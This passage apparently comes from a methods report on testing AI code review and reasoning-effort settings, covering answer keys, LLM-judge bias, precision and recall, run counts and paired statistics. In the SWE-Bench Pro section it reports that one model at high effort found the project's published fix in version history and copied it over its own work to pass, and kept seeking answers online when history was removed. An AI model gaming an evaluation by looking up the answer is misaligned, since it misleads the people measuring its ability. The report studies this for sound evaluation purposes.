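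Rules can also be too strict. In one c-CRAB case, a human reviewer objected that a database field limited to 200 characters might be too short and asked for a type with no limit. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested raising it or adding a note to the documentation. An LLM judge accepted this as the same concern, but the c-CRAB test rejected it because the revised code did not contain the type the human had requested. The judge is right if the goal is to measure whether the review found the defect, though the test is more useful for checking whether the review led to the proper fix.

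*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* used a rule that is easy to audit. Two people judged each review, and a judge could count a concern as covered only after copying out a continuous passage that raised the same concern in the same direction.

### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

The `strncpy` case illustrates a problem that Lu and colleagues measured on a larger scale. They gave ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the vulnerable and patched versions of code for 114 catalogued vulnerabilities, or 228 samples in all. They tested each sample with two prompts. Both included the code with related functions and definitions, and the second also named the type of weakness to look for. Each of the 4,560 answers had to include a verdict and a root cause.

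GPT-5 drafted a reference explanation for each vulnerability from the fixes, bug reports and developers' discussions, and it also compared every root cause with the reference. For 100 of the vulnerabilities, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing the draft, and their conclusions matched it every time. People resolved the other 14, where the evidence was unclear or conflicting.

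The models gave wrong reasoning for 725 (30.3%) of their 2,394 correct verdicts. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness. The researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's judgements by hand and found errors in 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the true share is about 29%.

Half of the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would be right half of the time. The ten models together were right 52.5% of the time. Many of their correct verdicts were presumably luck, which would explain why the reasoning behind them was so often wrong. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B with the basic prompt flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions of the code in fewer than 30% of pairs.

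Lu and colleagues also tested whether correct reasoning depended on superficial features of the code. They took 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection with planted flaws, and first removed giveaways such as comments reading "FLAW". They then renamed variables and inserted unused code without changing what the programs did. With the basic prompt, the models' average reasoning score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from about 53% to 27%. Good results on well-known test programs may therefore be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar code.

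These models are old by late-2026 standards, and most could see only the code in the prompt. In an exploratory test by the same researchers, Claude Code and Codex, which can fetch more of the repository themselves, reached reasoning scores of 78% and 81%. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current tools, but it is good evidence that scoring against verdicts alone can give a configuration credit for vulnerabilities it did not correctly identify.

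### Language models as judges

Most large benchmarks use an LLM judge because matching thousands of findings by hand is slow. How well this works depends on what the judge has to decide. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four developers to score a tenth of the AI review comments and compared several automatic methods with the developers' scores. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

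| Method | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference comment | 0.21 to 0.27 |
| LLM gives the comment a quality score | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| LLM decides whether the comment identifies a specific defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The narrow question worked best, but 0.73 still allows a fair number of errors. If these errors affect both configurations equally, they mostly make the difference between them harder to detect. Errors that favour one configuration are worse, because they can make a difference appear where none exists.

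Language models often favour their own output. In a test on medical answers reported in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Comparing rankings of the same answer matters because a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work on this confusion between bias and quality, and evidence that judges favour other models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, but two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down.

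Family bias should affect two effort levels of the same model about equally. It is a bigger problem when the models come from different makers, or when the judge belongs to one of the tiers under test. Judges also tend to rate longer answers higher, which could favour a high-effort run that explains each finding at length.

The judge, human or model, should not know which configuration produced a finding. A judge who knows may accept a doubtful finding from the expensive model and reject the same finding from the cheap one. The tester can remove model names and effort labels, rewrite every finding in the same format and shuffle the findings from all runs together. Hiding names removed only about 8% of the bias in the medical study, so it is safer to also choose a judge from a maker with no model in the comparison and have a person score a random sample independently.

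### The Martian benchmark and MCR-Bench

Martian's *Code Review Bench* is a public benchmark from a research lab that makes none of the review tools it ranks. Its offline part has 50 real pull requests from five open-source projects: Sentry, Grafana, Cal.com, Discourse and Keycloak. People selected the "golden comments", the problems a good reviewer should catch, and gave each a severity. Kumar and colleagues used 136 of them, while Qodo gives the number as 173. The version matters because a tool that matches 60 golden comments has a recall of 44% with the smaller key and 35% with the larger.

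Martian's software splits each review into separate issues and groups duplicates, so a tool is not penalised for making the same point twice. An LLM judge then decides whether an issue and a golden comment describe the same underlying problem. Martian keeps separate results for each judge because judges score differently.

The key has known gaps. Bansal (2026), in *CodeRabbit tops the first independent AI code review benchmark*, writes that the key began with data from two other vendors and that some findings counted as false positives were real problems. Bansal works for CodeRabbit, whose review tool scored lower on this part of the benchmark, but Qodo, a competitor, also reports that the key is incomplete. Qodo adds that Martian has not formally checked its judges against human labels, and that the Greptile, Augment and Martian tests all draw on the same collection of 50 pull requests.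 Similar results on all three tests are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear.

Martian also has an online part, which compares review bots' comments on new pull requests with what the developers then fix. New code avoids the memorisation problem. But each bot reviews different projects, and a developer may ignore a correct comment, so this part measures how often developers act on comments more than how many defects a tool finds.

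Zheng and colleagues built MCR-Bench, a benchmark of code reviews that go through several rounds. It has 2,269 tasks in five programming languages, with an average of 3.8 rounds per task. In each round, the model receives the current diff and the earlier discussion. The answer key records each defect's location, type, severity and state (new, open, resolved or reopened). A model can therefore fail by missing a defect or by reporting one that the author has already fixed.

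To build the answer key for MCR-Bench, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to extract defects from the original reviewers' comments. They ran this process three times, kept only tasks with consistent results and had developers verify them. These checks make the key more reliable but may have removed the hardest cases. The key also lacks any defects that the original reviewers missed. Only about 35% of the listed defects affect how the software behaves, and most of the others concern things such as naming, layout, code structure and tests. Just 0.63% concern security or privacy, so a high score on MCR-Bench is little evidence of skill at finding vulnerabilities.

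### Choosing between precision and recall

A change of configuration often improves precision and reduces recall, or the reverse. To combine them in one score, researchers often use

*F*β = (1 + β²) · *P* · *R* / (β² · *P* + *R*)

where *P* is precision, *R* is recall and β sets the weighting. F1 weights them equally, F0.5 favours precision and F2 favours recall. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AACR-Bench both inside Claude Code and with only the diff and the pull request's description. Applying the formula to their precision and recall figures gives:

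| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 39.9% | 10.1% | 25.1% | 16.1% | 11.9% |
| Diff and description only | 8.7% | 42.9% | 10.3% | 14.5% | 24.0% |

Claude Code scores more than twice as high as the simpler setup on F0.5, the simpler setup scores twice as high on F2, and their F1 scores are close. Anyone who chose the weighting after seeing these figures could make either configuration the winner.

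Review vendors have emphasised different metrics from Martian's online results. In early 2026, CodeRabbit announced that it was first on F1 and recall. Baz announced that it was first on precision and showed a chart of F0.5 scores. Both claims can be true. Baz says it optimises for precision because teams ignore a noisy reviewer. That is reasonable, but a buyer looking for rare and serious vulnerabilities might well prefer recall.

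A tester can make the choice more concrete by deciding how many false alarms one more real defect is worth. On the AACR-Bench key of 1,505 issues, the percentages work out to about 152 real findings and 229 false ones for Claude Code, against about 645 real and 6,770 false ones for the simpler setup. Each additional real finding therefore comes with about 13 false alarms. At ten minutes per false alarm, that is more than two hours of work, which may be worthwhile for a vulnerability in a payment system but not for a badly named variable. The tester should write down the acceptable number for each severity level before the first run, along with the matching rule and the choice of judge.

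## Running the comparison: what to hold fixed, how many runs, and how to read the difference

Once the answer key and scoring rules exist, the tester can rerun the review. As far as the tester can control, the runs should differ only in the setting under test, because any other difference could also explain the result.

1. Write down a prediction: which configuration will do better, on which measure, and by how much.
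2. Freeze the code, prompt, tools, harness version and output limit.
3. List the configurations: the original one, one with only the effort changed, one with only the model changed, and one with both changed.
4. Decide how many runs each configuration gets, and shuffle all the runs into a random order.
5. Record why each run ended, and keep the runs that failed.
6. Score the findings without knowing which configuration produced them.

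The prediction should specify one main comparison. Five effort levels make ten pairs. If effort had no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The figure is somewhat lower when tests share runs, but a tester who compares every pair will still often find a false difference.

The settings to hold fixed include any that the tester may have forgotten. In *Bug Hunt Bench*, Huryn (2026) tested coding agents on 105 bugs in two production codebases and found that a personal setting on the test computer had been present in every run. On a model with a one-million-token context window, it would have made Claude Code compress the conversation about every 300,000 tokens. Huryn removed it before testing Opus 5.5.

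The original configuration needs fresh runs too. People complain about reviews that turned out badly, so the original run is probably worse than its configuration's average, and a rerun at any setting will tend to look better. In Huryn's test, three identical runs of Sonnet 5.5 at max effort fixed 57, 54 and 43 bugs. A customer who got the 43-bug run and tried again would probably have seen an improvement without changing anything.

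Running the configurations in random order protects the comparison against changes at the provider. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran coding agents hundreds of times on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They point out that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time. They ran the smaller model a day before the larger one, so an overnight change at the provider would count as part of the difference between the models. A tester can avoid this by working in rounds, each with one run of every configuration in a new random order.

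### Why tier and effort have to vary together

Changing one factor at a time shows what effort does for one model and what the model does at one effort level. To see whether effort matters more for one tier than another, the tester also needs the combination in which both have changed. Huryn's averages for two Anthropic models, over three runs each, show why:

| Bugs fixed, of 105 | xhigh | max | Gain from effort |
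|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 5.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36.0 | 51.3 | 15.3 |

At xhigh effort, Sonnet, the lower tier, fixed as many bugs as Opus. At max, Opus fixed 5.7 more, for a total of 41.7. From those three results alone, we would expect Sonnet at max to fix 41.7 bugs too, but it fixed 51.3. The gain from effort was 9.6 bugs larger for Sonnet than for Opus, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

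With only three runs, that figure is uncertain. If all the Sonnet runs at max had scored 43, like the worst of them, the gain would have been 7, hardly more than for Opus. A Sonnet run at max also took 287 minutes on average and cost about $154, against 67 minutes and $59 for Opus, so the interaction may reflect how Anthropic calibrated the level for each model. Finally, Huryn gives no credit for bugs that an agent reported but didn't fix.

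A comparison that changes both model and effort can't separate their effects unless it also tests the combinations in between. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) report that Opus 4.7 at max effort agreed less well with their answer key than Opus 4.6 at medium, at more than five times the cost. They work for Snyk, which sells the conventional security scanner whose findings served as the key. They ran neither Opus 4.6 at max nor Opus 4.7 at medium, so the lower agreement could come from the newer model, the higher effort or both.

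### Faults that look like an effect of effort

Some faults affect one effort level more than another. For example, a high-effort run reaches the output limit sooner. Latitude, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, had its first run of Opus 5 at max effort cut off this way. If it had scored the truncated answer, high effort would have looked harmful. If any response stops because of length, the tester should raise the limit for every configuration and repeat the runs. Raising it only at high effort would mean that the configurations differed in both effort and output limit.

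A refusal can be mistaken for a missed defect, so a comparison should report the success rate both with and without refusals. Latitude's *benchmarking frontier models as coding agents* describes a July 2026 test that gave each of five models 82 attempts at fixing bugs. Safety classifiers stopped Claude Fable 5 in 29 of its runs, usually before it had used a tool. It solved 44 of the other 53, which is 83% of the runs it attempted but only 54% of all 82. The 83% figure is a better guide to the model's ability, and the 54% figure is a better guide to what a customer would get.

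High effort also gives an agent more tool calls, which it could use to find the published fix for a test defect. The gain would then come from looking up the answer.

The system prompt can also change along with the setting. Suppose a Claude Code user on default settings compared a session on 6 April 2026 with one on 17 April, after moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Between the two sessions, the effort rose from medium to xhigh, the model changed, and Anthropic added its length limits to the system prompt on 16 April. Any of these three changes could have made the result better or worse.

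One of Huryn's runs of GPT-5.6 Sol at max lasted 156 minutes, used up the account's quota and produced no report. Huryn left it out of the average, which is reasonable for a single run. But high-effort runs last longer, so they are more likely to hit quotas and time limits. If the tester drops many of them, the remaining runs may be the ones that happened to go smoothly, so the results should include the number of dropped runs for each configuration.

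### Latitude's test of five effort levels

In August 2026, Latitude tested a claim from Reddit that Opus 5 gets worse at coding above high effort. The evidence for the claim included the model's scores on the FrontierCode benchmark, which were 44.4% at xhigh and 43.3% at max. Latitude regarded a 1.1-point gap from a single run as noise, but took more seriously the benchmark developer's explanation that at max the model rewrote code it hadn't been asked to change, which was scored as an error. Latitude published a prediction that scores would peak at a middle effort level and fall at the top, then made 155 runs across all five levels for a total of $26.79.

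Latitude did two kinds of runs. In one, the agent had a failing set of tests and a tool to run them, so it could test a fix and try again if it failed. These runs used six bugs that each involved several files, with three attempts per bug at every level. In the other, the agent had only a bug report and the source code, and Latitude checked the fix afterwards against tests the agent had never seen. These runs used one bug, with 13 attempts per level.

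That bug is in a helper called `once`, which should run a function only the first time an event occurs. The event bus, the code that announces events, copies its list of listeners before it calls them. If the same event occurs again while the bus is working through its copy, `once` removes itself from the list but stays in the copy, so the function runs twice. The correct fix is a guard of about five lines in `once`, though it is tempting to rewrite the event bus so that it no longer works from a copy.

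| Effort | Solved with tests available | Solved with tests hidden |
|---|---|---|
| low | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| medium | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| high | 18 of 18 | 1 of 13 |
| xhigh | 18 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| max | 18 of 18 | 8 of 13 |

The prediction was wrong. With tests hidden, results improved towards the top of the range and never declined. If effort had no effect, a trend at least this strong would appear about twice in 100,000 experiments (p = 0.000018). The difference between low and max is also larger than chance would plausibly produce (p = 0.0017). The data don't establish that max is better than xhigh, the level below it (p = 0.11).

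Latitude read the records of all 65 hidden-test runs. In the failed runs, the agent diagnosed the bug correctly but then rewrote the event bus, changing a return value that the hidden tests check. In the successful runs at max effort, the agent went back to `once`, added the guard and did not change the event bus. The prompt told the agent to change as little as possible, and Latitude suspects that higher effort made the model follow this instruction more closely. This explanation could reconcile the result with FrontierCode, but Latitude had not tested it.

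The failed runs had already identified the defect's cause, which matters more for code review than the solve counts do, because a reviewer only has to report the defect. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning effort kept the agent from making unnecessary changes to this program, but weak evidence that it helps a model find defects. The agent also started from a report that described the symptom, which a reviewer wouldn't have.

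When tests were available, low effort already solved everything, so no higher level could have done better. Eighteen successes also don't prove that a configuration never fails, because one that fails 15% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding 18 times in a row.

Latitude chose the hidden-test bug because it was the only one in its collection on which models had ever performed differently. In the July test, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the group, fixed it in all 13 attempts at its default effort. Claude-based agents wrote the tasks for that test, which Latitude acknowledges could introduce bias. Latitude also has a commercial interest in its advice to give agents a way to check their work, though it published the tasks, the harness and the raw results.

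When tests were available, max effort cost 1.9 times as much per solved bug as low effort, for the same result. With tests hidden, the cost per attempt rose from $0.075 at low effort to $0.386 at max. Among the max runs, failures used more output tokens than successes (a median of 10,535 against 8,282), and the longest run failed. Runs that get into difficulty also go on longer, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm.

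### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same configuration can give different answers even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, is set to zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two such runs on the same task. Their output was identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Small numerical differences in how the servers carry out the computation are enough to cause such a split.

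Vulnerability detection has the same problem. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs, although Gemini came close.

Suppose that a configuration finds a particular defect with probability *p* on each run. The chance that it misses the defect in *n* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest hit rate that is still reasonably compatible with no hits at all:

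*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a hit | True hit rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Three failed attempts at low effort are therefore compatible with a setting that finds the defect more often than not.

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published an early test with enough runs to measure low hit rates, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He used a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. He gave each model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it to look for this kind of flaw and asked it to report nothing rather than risk a false report. In 100 runs each, OpenAI's o3 found the flaw 8 times, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times and Claude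 Sonnet 3.5 never did.

The data are too thin to support Heelan's description of o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this benchmark. Two models with equal hit rates would produce a gap this large about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.21). The difference between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much more convincing (p ≈ 0.007). With ten runs per model instead of 100, and the hit rates Heelan measured, there would be about a one-in-three chance that both o3 and Sonnet 3.7 missed the flaw in every run.

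He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, including the code from the first test, and it found the flaw once in 100 runs. That drop from 8 hits to 1 (p ≈ 0.035) is better supported than the gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.7. The larger test also turned up a second vulnerability, previously unknown to Heelan, which an answer key with only the first flaw would have scored as a false finding. In the smaller test o3 produced 28 false reports, or 3.5 for every hit. (Heelan's counts for o3, including 66 runs that reported no bug, add up to 102, so they can't all be counts of separate runs.)

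Scores averaged over many tasks are steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations ten times each on 500 programming tasks, and the best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The number of runs per configuration needed to detect a difference *d* is roughly

*n* ≈ 16 · σ² / *d*²

where σ is the standard deviation between identical runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With σ at 1.5 points, which was typical in their data, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs and a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

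A single project usually has fewer than 500 tasks, and its results vary more between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task. When they drew three runs from each of two pairings, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that separating the agents reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs per setting are enough to detect a large effect, such as the difference between never and nearly always finding a defect, but not the modest differences that most arguments about effort are about.

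### Comparing at equal cost

Comparing one low-effort run with one high-effort run favours the high setting if the low one is much cheaper. Suppose a low-effort run finds a defect 10% of the time, and a high-effort run costs ten times as much and finds it half the time. The high-effort run does better than a single low-effort run, but ten low-effort runs cost the same and find the defect at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

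But the ten runs also produce ten sets of false findings. Tal and colleagues repeated each of their scans of small JavaScript programs five times. Over the five runs, Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort reported 36 different findings that matched the answer key, 29 of them in every run. It also reported 60 that didn't match, 37 of them in only one run. Pooling the runs therefore added few known vulnerabilities but many other reports to check. Some of those reports were probably real, since the models found a likely SQL injection (a way to slip commands into a database query) that Snyk's scanner had missed.

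A stable number of findings can hide this variation. If two identical scans each report 130 findings but have only 65 in common, anyone who pools them has 195 different findings to check.

Whether repeated cheap runs help also depends on whether the user can recognise a good result. In Latitude's hidden-test condition, five attempts at low effort cost about as much as one at max. Low effort had no successes in 13 attempts, which is still consistent with a true success rate of 21%. At that rate, five attempts would include at least one success 68% of the time, compared with 62% for a single attempt at max. The data therefore don't rule out that low effort was better value, but without tests the user couldn't tell which of the five fixes was right.

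### Comparing the same defects at both levels

Suppose that a tester has a key of 100 defects and runs one review at low effort and one at high effort on the same code:

| | Found at high | Missed at high |
|---|---|---|
| **Found at low** | 40 | 10 |
| **Missed at low** | 22 | 28 |

The low-effort run found 50 of the 100 defects and the high-effort run found 62, a gain of 12 percentage points. Both runs found 40 defects and both missed 28, so only the other 32 help to decide which setting is better. Of those, the high-effort run found 22 and the low-effort run found 10.

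If effort made no difference, each of these 32 defects would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 32 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10. There are 2³², or about 4,295 million, possible sequences of heads and tails. About 107.6 million of them, or 2.5%, contain 22 or more heads, and the same number contain 22 or more tails. Adding the two probabilities gives a two-sided p-value of 0.050.

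This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass-or-fail results. The p-value is almost exactly at the usual threshold of 0.05 (0.0501 to four decimal places), and values of 0.049 and 0.051 should be read as nearly the same evidence. The choice of formula can also move a result across the threshold. A common approximation squares the difference between the two counts, divides by their sum and looks up the result in a table. Here it gives 12²/32 = 4.5 and a p-value of 0.034. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar split on a public leaderboard, where the approximate test gave 0.049 and the exact one 0.054. The tester should choose which version to use before seeing the data.

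Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some defects are easy for every configuration and others are hard for all of them. If the two runs had reviewed different sets of 100 defects, one set might have been easier, and 62 against 50 would give a p-value of about 0.09. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a benchmark with 164 questions, where an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points and a paired one about 8. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowers the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

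Wang also separates two sources of uncertainty that a tester can easily confuse. Results vary between runs on the same questions, and they also depend on which questions were chosen. More runs reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. A hundred runs on one pull request can measure very precisely how much reasoning effort helps on that pull request, but they show little about how much it helps on others.

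The coin-toss argument assumes that the 32 defects are independent, and in a code review they often aren't. If 12 of the 22 were in one file that the low-effort run never opened, they are closer to a single toss than to 12. It is safer to compare by file or pull request. For each one, the tester averages the hit rate over all the runs at each effort level and subtracts the low-effort average from the high-effort average. If effort has no effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. A short program can randomly flip the signs of these differences ten thousand times and count how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

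### The share of failures removed

A p-value doesn't show how much of the problem the setting explains. For that, the tester needs the share of failures removed. Let *b* be the number of defects found only at the higher setting, *c* the number found only at the lower one, and *d* the number that both missed. The lower setting failed on *b* + *d* defects and the higher one on *c* + *d*. The share is the drop in failures divided by the original number:

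((*b* + *d*) − (*c* + *d*)) / (*b* + *d*) = (*b* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*)

In the example, this is (22 − 10) / (22 + 28), or 24%. High effort reduced the number of failures by about a quarter, and 28 of the original 50 failures occurred at both settings.

Subtracting losses from gains measures the effect of higher effort better than counting gains alone. The high-effort run found 22 of the 50 defects that the low-effort run missed, or 44%, but it also missed 10 that the low-effort run found, so the net gain is 12, or 24%. Counting only gains also treats luck as an effect of effort. Suppose the tester reran the review at low effort, and the second run found 11 defects that the first had missed but missed 11 that the first had found. Counting only gains would show a 22% reduction in failures even though the setting had not changed. Gains and losses between identical configurations balance on average,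 so the net figure averages zero when the setting has no effect.

A 95% interval for the 12-point gain runs from about 1 to 23 points. Dividing those limits by the 50% failure rate at low effort shows that the low setting could explain anywhere from roughly 2% to 46% of the failures.

For a complaint about one missed defect, the tester can calculate the share from repeated runs on that defect. If low effort finds it in 10% of runs and high effort in 60%, the failure rate falls from 90% to 40%, and the share is (90% − 40%) / 90%, or 56%. High effort would then make this kind of miss less than half as common. The tester still wouldn't know whether it would have prevented the original miss, because high effort also misses the defect in 40% of runs.

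The shares of failures removed by different changes can add up to more than 100%, because more than one change can prevent the same failure. In Latitude's hidden-test runs, raising effort from low to max cut the failures from 13 of 13 to 5 of 13, removing 62% of them. When Latitude kept effort low but gave the agent the tests, none of the runs failed, although there were only three such runs on this bug. A high share for effort therefore doesn't show whether a cheaper change would have worked as well.

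## What happened when only the effort was changed

The closest published test to security analysis is *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, September 2026). It gave coding agents the source code of real C and C++ programs and asked for an input that makes the program take a particular branch. A branch is a point where the code goes one way or another depending on a condition, such as whether a length exceeds 64 bytes. An analyst who suspects a flaw behind such a condition needs the same kind of input to show that an attacker could reach it.

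### Finding an input that reaches a branch

The tasks come from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of mutated inputs and keeps those that reach new code. When the fuzzer reached a branch for the first time, Shi and colleagues recorded the location and the input, then hid the input from the agents. Each task therefore has a known solution, and the test doesn't depend on a complete list of the program's vulnerabilities. The 60 tasks cover 16 programs, including PHP, OpenSSL and curl.

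The agent earns 2 points for taking the branch, 1 point for reaching the function that contains it, and a fraction of a point for getting part of the way. Only a score of 2 counts as a pass. The agent has only the source code in one mode, while in the other it can also submit a candidate input to a checker, see the score and try again.

Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, inside Claude Code at three effort levels, with one attempt per task at each level.

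| Mode | Effort | Missed the function | Reached the function only | Took the branch | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | low | 13 | 32 | 15 | 25.0% |
| With feedback | medium | 10 | 33 | 17 | 28.3% |
| With feedback | high | 14 | 23 | 23 | 38.3% |
| Without feedback | low | 26 | 30 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Without feedback | medium | 27 | 31 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Without feedback | high | 23 | 26 | 11 | 18.3% |

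With feedback, moving from low to high effort cut failures by 18%, from 45 to 37. Without feedback, it cut them by 12.5%, from 56 to 49. Most failures therefore happened at both effort levels. Feedback helped the low-effort agent more than raising its effort did, increasing the number of tasks it passed from 4 to 15.

The gain with feedback could be due to chance. Treating the low and high results as separate samples gives p ≈ 0.17 with Fisher's exact test and 0.12 with a common approximation. A 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 30. A paired test might be more sensitive, but it would need the result for each task. Using the earlier formula for the number of runs, with σ² = *p*(1 − *p*) for a pass-or-fail result, reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 195 attempts per level, rather than the 60 that were run.

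The evidence is stronger with both modes combined. The agent passed 19 of 120 attempts at low effort and 34 of 120 at high (p ≈ 0.03), although those attempts cover only 60 different tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that results don't rise steadily with effort, because without feedback the agent passed 2 attempts at medium effort and 4 at low. That difference is too small to interpret.

They also ran GLM-5.1 once at its default effort for their main ranking but did not say which level that is. It passed 14 tasks with feedback and one without, both fewer than in the low-effort run. If the default is high, the same configuration passed 23 tasks in one run and 14 in another, a larger difference than the one between low and high. The levels may also differ less than their names suggest, given that the successor model, GLM-5.2, has no reasoning level below high.

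SWE-Test specifies which branch the agent must reach, so the agent does much less searching than a real security review requires. It also can't measure false alarms, because a wrong input fails. A model that did well on it might still report a lot of harmless code as vulnerable.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues published a much broader comparison in October 2026. They tested eight models on four benchmarks and, for each model and benchmark, changed the effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and any harness the same. None of the tasks is code review. AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the model answers each in a single response. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent tries to resolve real issues in existing codebases, and the researchers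 used a sample of 44.

Higher effort helped most clearly on mathematics. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72% of its AIME attempts at low effort and 97% at xhigh, which cut its failures by about 90%. Seven of the eight models did better at their highest level than at their lowest reasoning level; the exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell from 96% to 95%. These figures are less affected by luck than those for the agent tasks, because the models attempted each AIME problem ten times but each agent task only once per level.

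The agent results are less uniform. The table compares each model's lowest reasoning level with the highest level tested. The highest level was max for all models except those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were tested only up to xhigh because the researchers considered max too expensive.

| Model | Terminal-Bench (of 89) | SWE-Bench Pro, published fix available (of 44) | SWE-Bench Pro, published fix removed (of 44) |
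|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 → 63 | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58 → 66 | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 → 73 | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 → 67 | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64 → 64 | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | 28 → 33 | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 → 65 | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50 → 62 | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |
| All eight | 432 → 493 | 185 → 276 | 177 → 206 |
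| Share of failures removed | 22% | 54% | 17% |

The two SWE-Bench Pro columns differ because each task in the standard version comes with the project's version history, which can include the commit that fixed the issue. GPT-5.6 Sol read that commit on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

On one task from the Open Library project, Sol with reasoning switched off repaired a faulty validator in 15 calls to the model, for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, but then searched the history and found the official fix. It copied the fix over its own file and confirmed the two matched byte for byte. That took 27 calls and cost $1.00. The benchmark scored both runs as successes.

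Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked access to most of the internet. At xhigh, Sol still tried to look up an answer online on 68.2% of tasks. At its highest effort level, every model solved fewer tasks than it had in the standard version, and the gain from effort across all eight models fell from 91 tasks to 29. Some of that drop could be due to chance or to blocking legitimate research, but most of the apparent benefit of effort on the standard version probably came from finding the published fix. A test of AI code review that uses old public bugs could exaggerate the value of effort in the same way.

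Other rules are more likely to lower scores at higher effort levels, where runs cost more and usually take longer. SWE-Bench Pro counts a run that costs more than $5 as a failure even if the solution is correct, and Terminal-Bench stops runs at a time limit. The table is therefore a better guide to how the models perform within those limits than to what they could do without them.

### Tasks that higher effort lost

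A model's total can change little even when the model gains and loses many tasks. When effort rose from high to xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new Terminal-Bench tasks but failed eight it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest.

This is weak evidence that xhigh harmed Sol, because a split of eight to five could easily arise by chance (p = 0.58). Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for the same pattern in public results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run solved it at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Losses still appeared between every pair of neighbouring levels for all five models they could compare.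 Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh.

Chance can produce losses under this stricter rule too. If a model solves a task 30% of the time at both effort levels, the probability that it succeeds at least once in four runs at the lower level and fails all four at the higher one is (1 − 0.7⁴) × 0.7⁴, or about 18%. Sun and colleagues report that the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder. A user who gets a good review at low effort and a poor one at max may well have seen ordinary variation between runs.

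### Starting low and trying again

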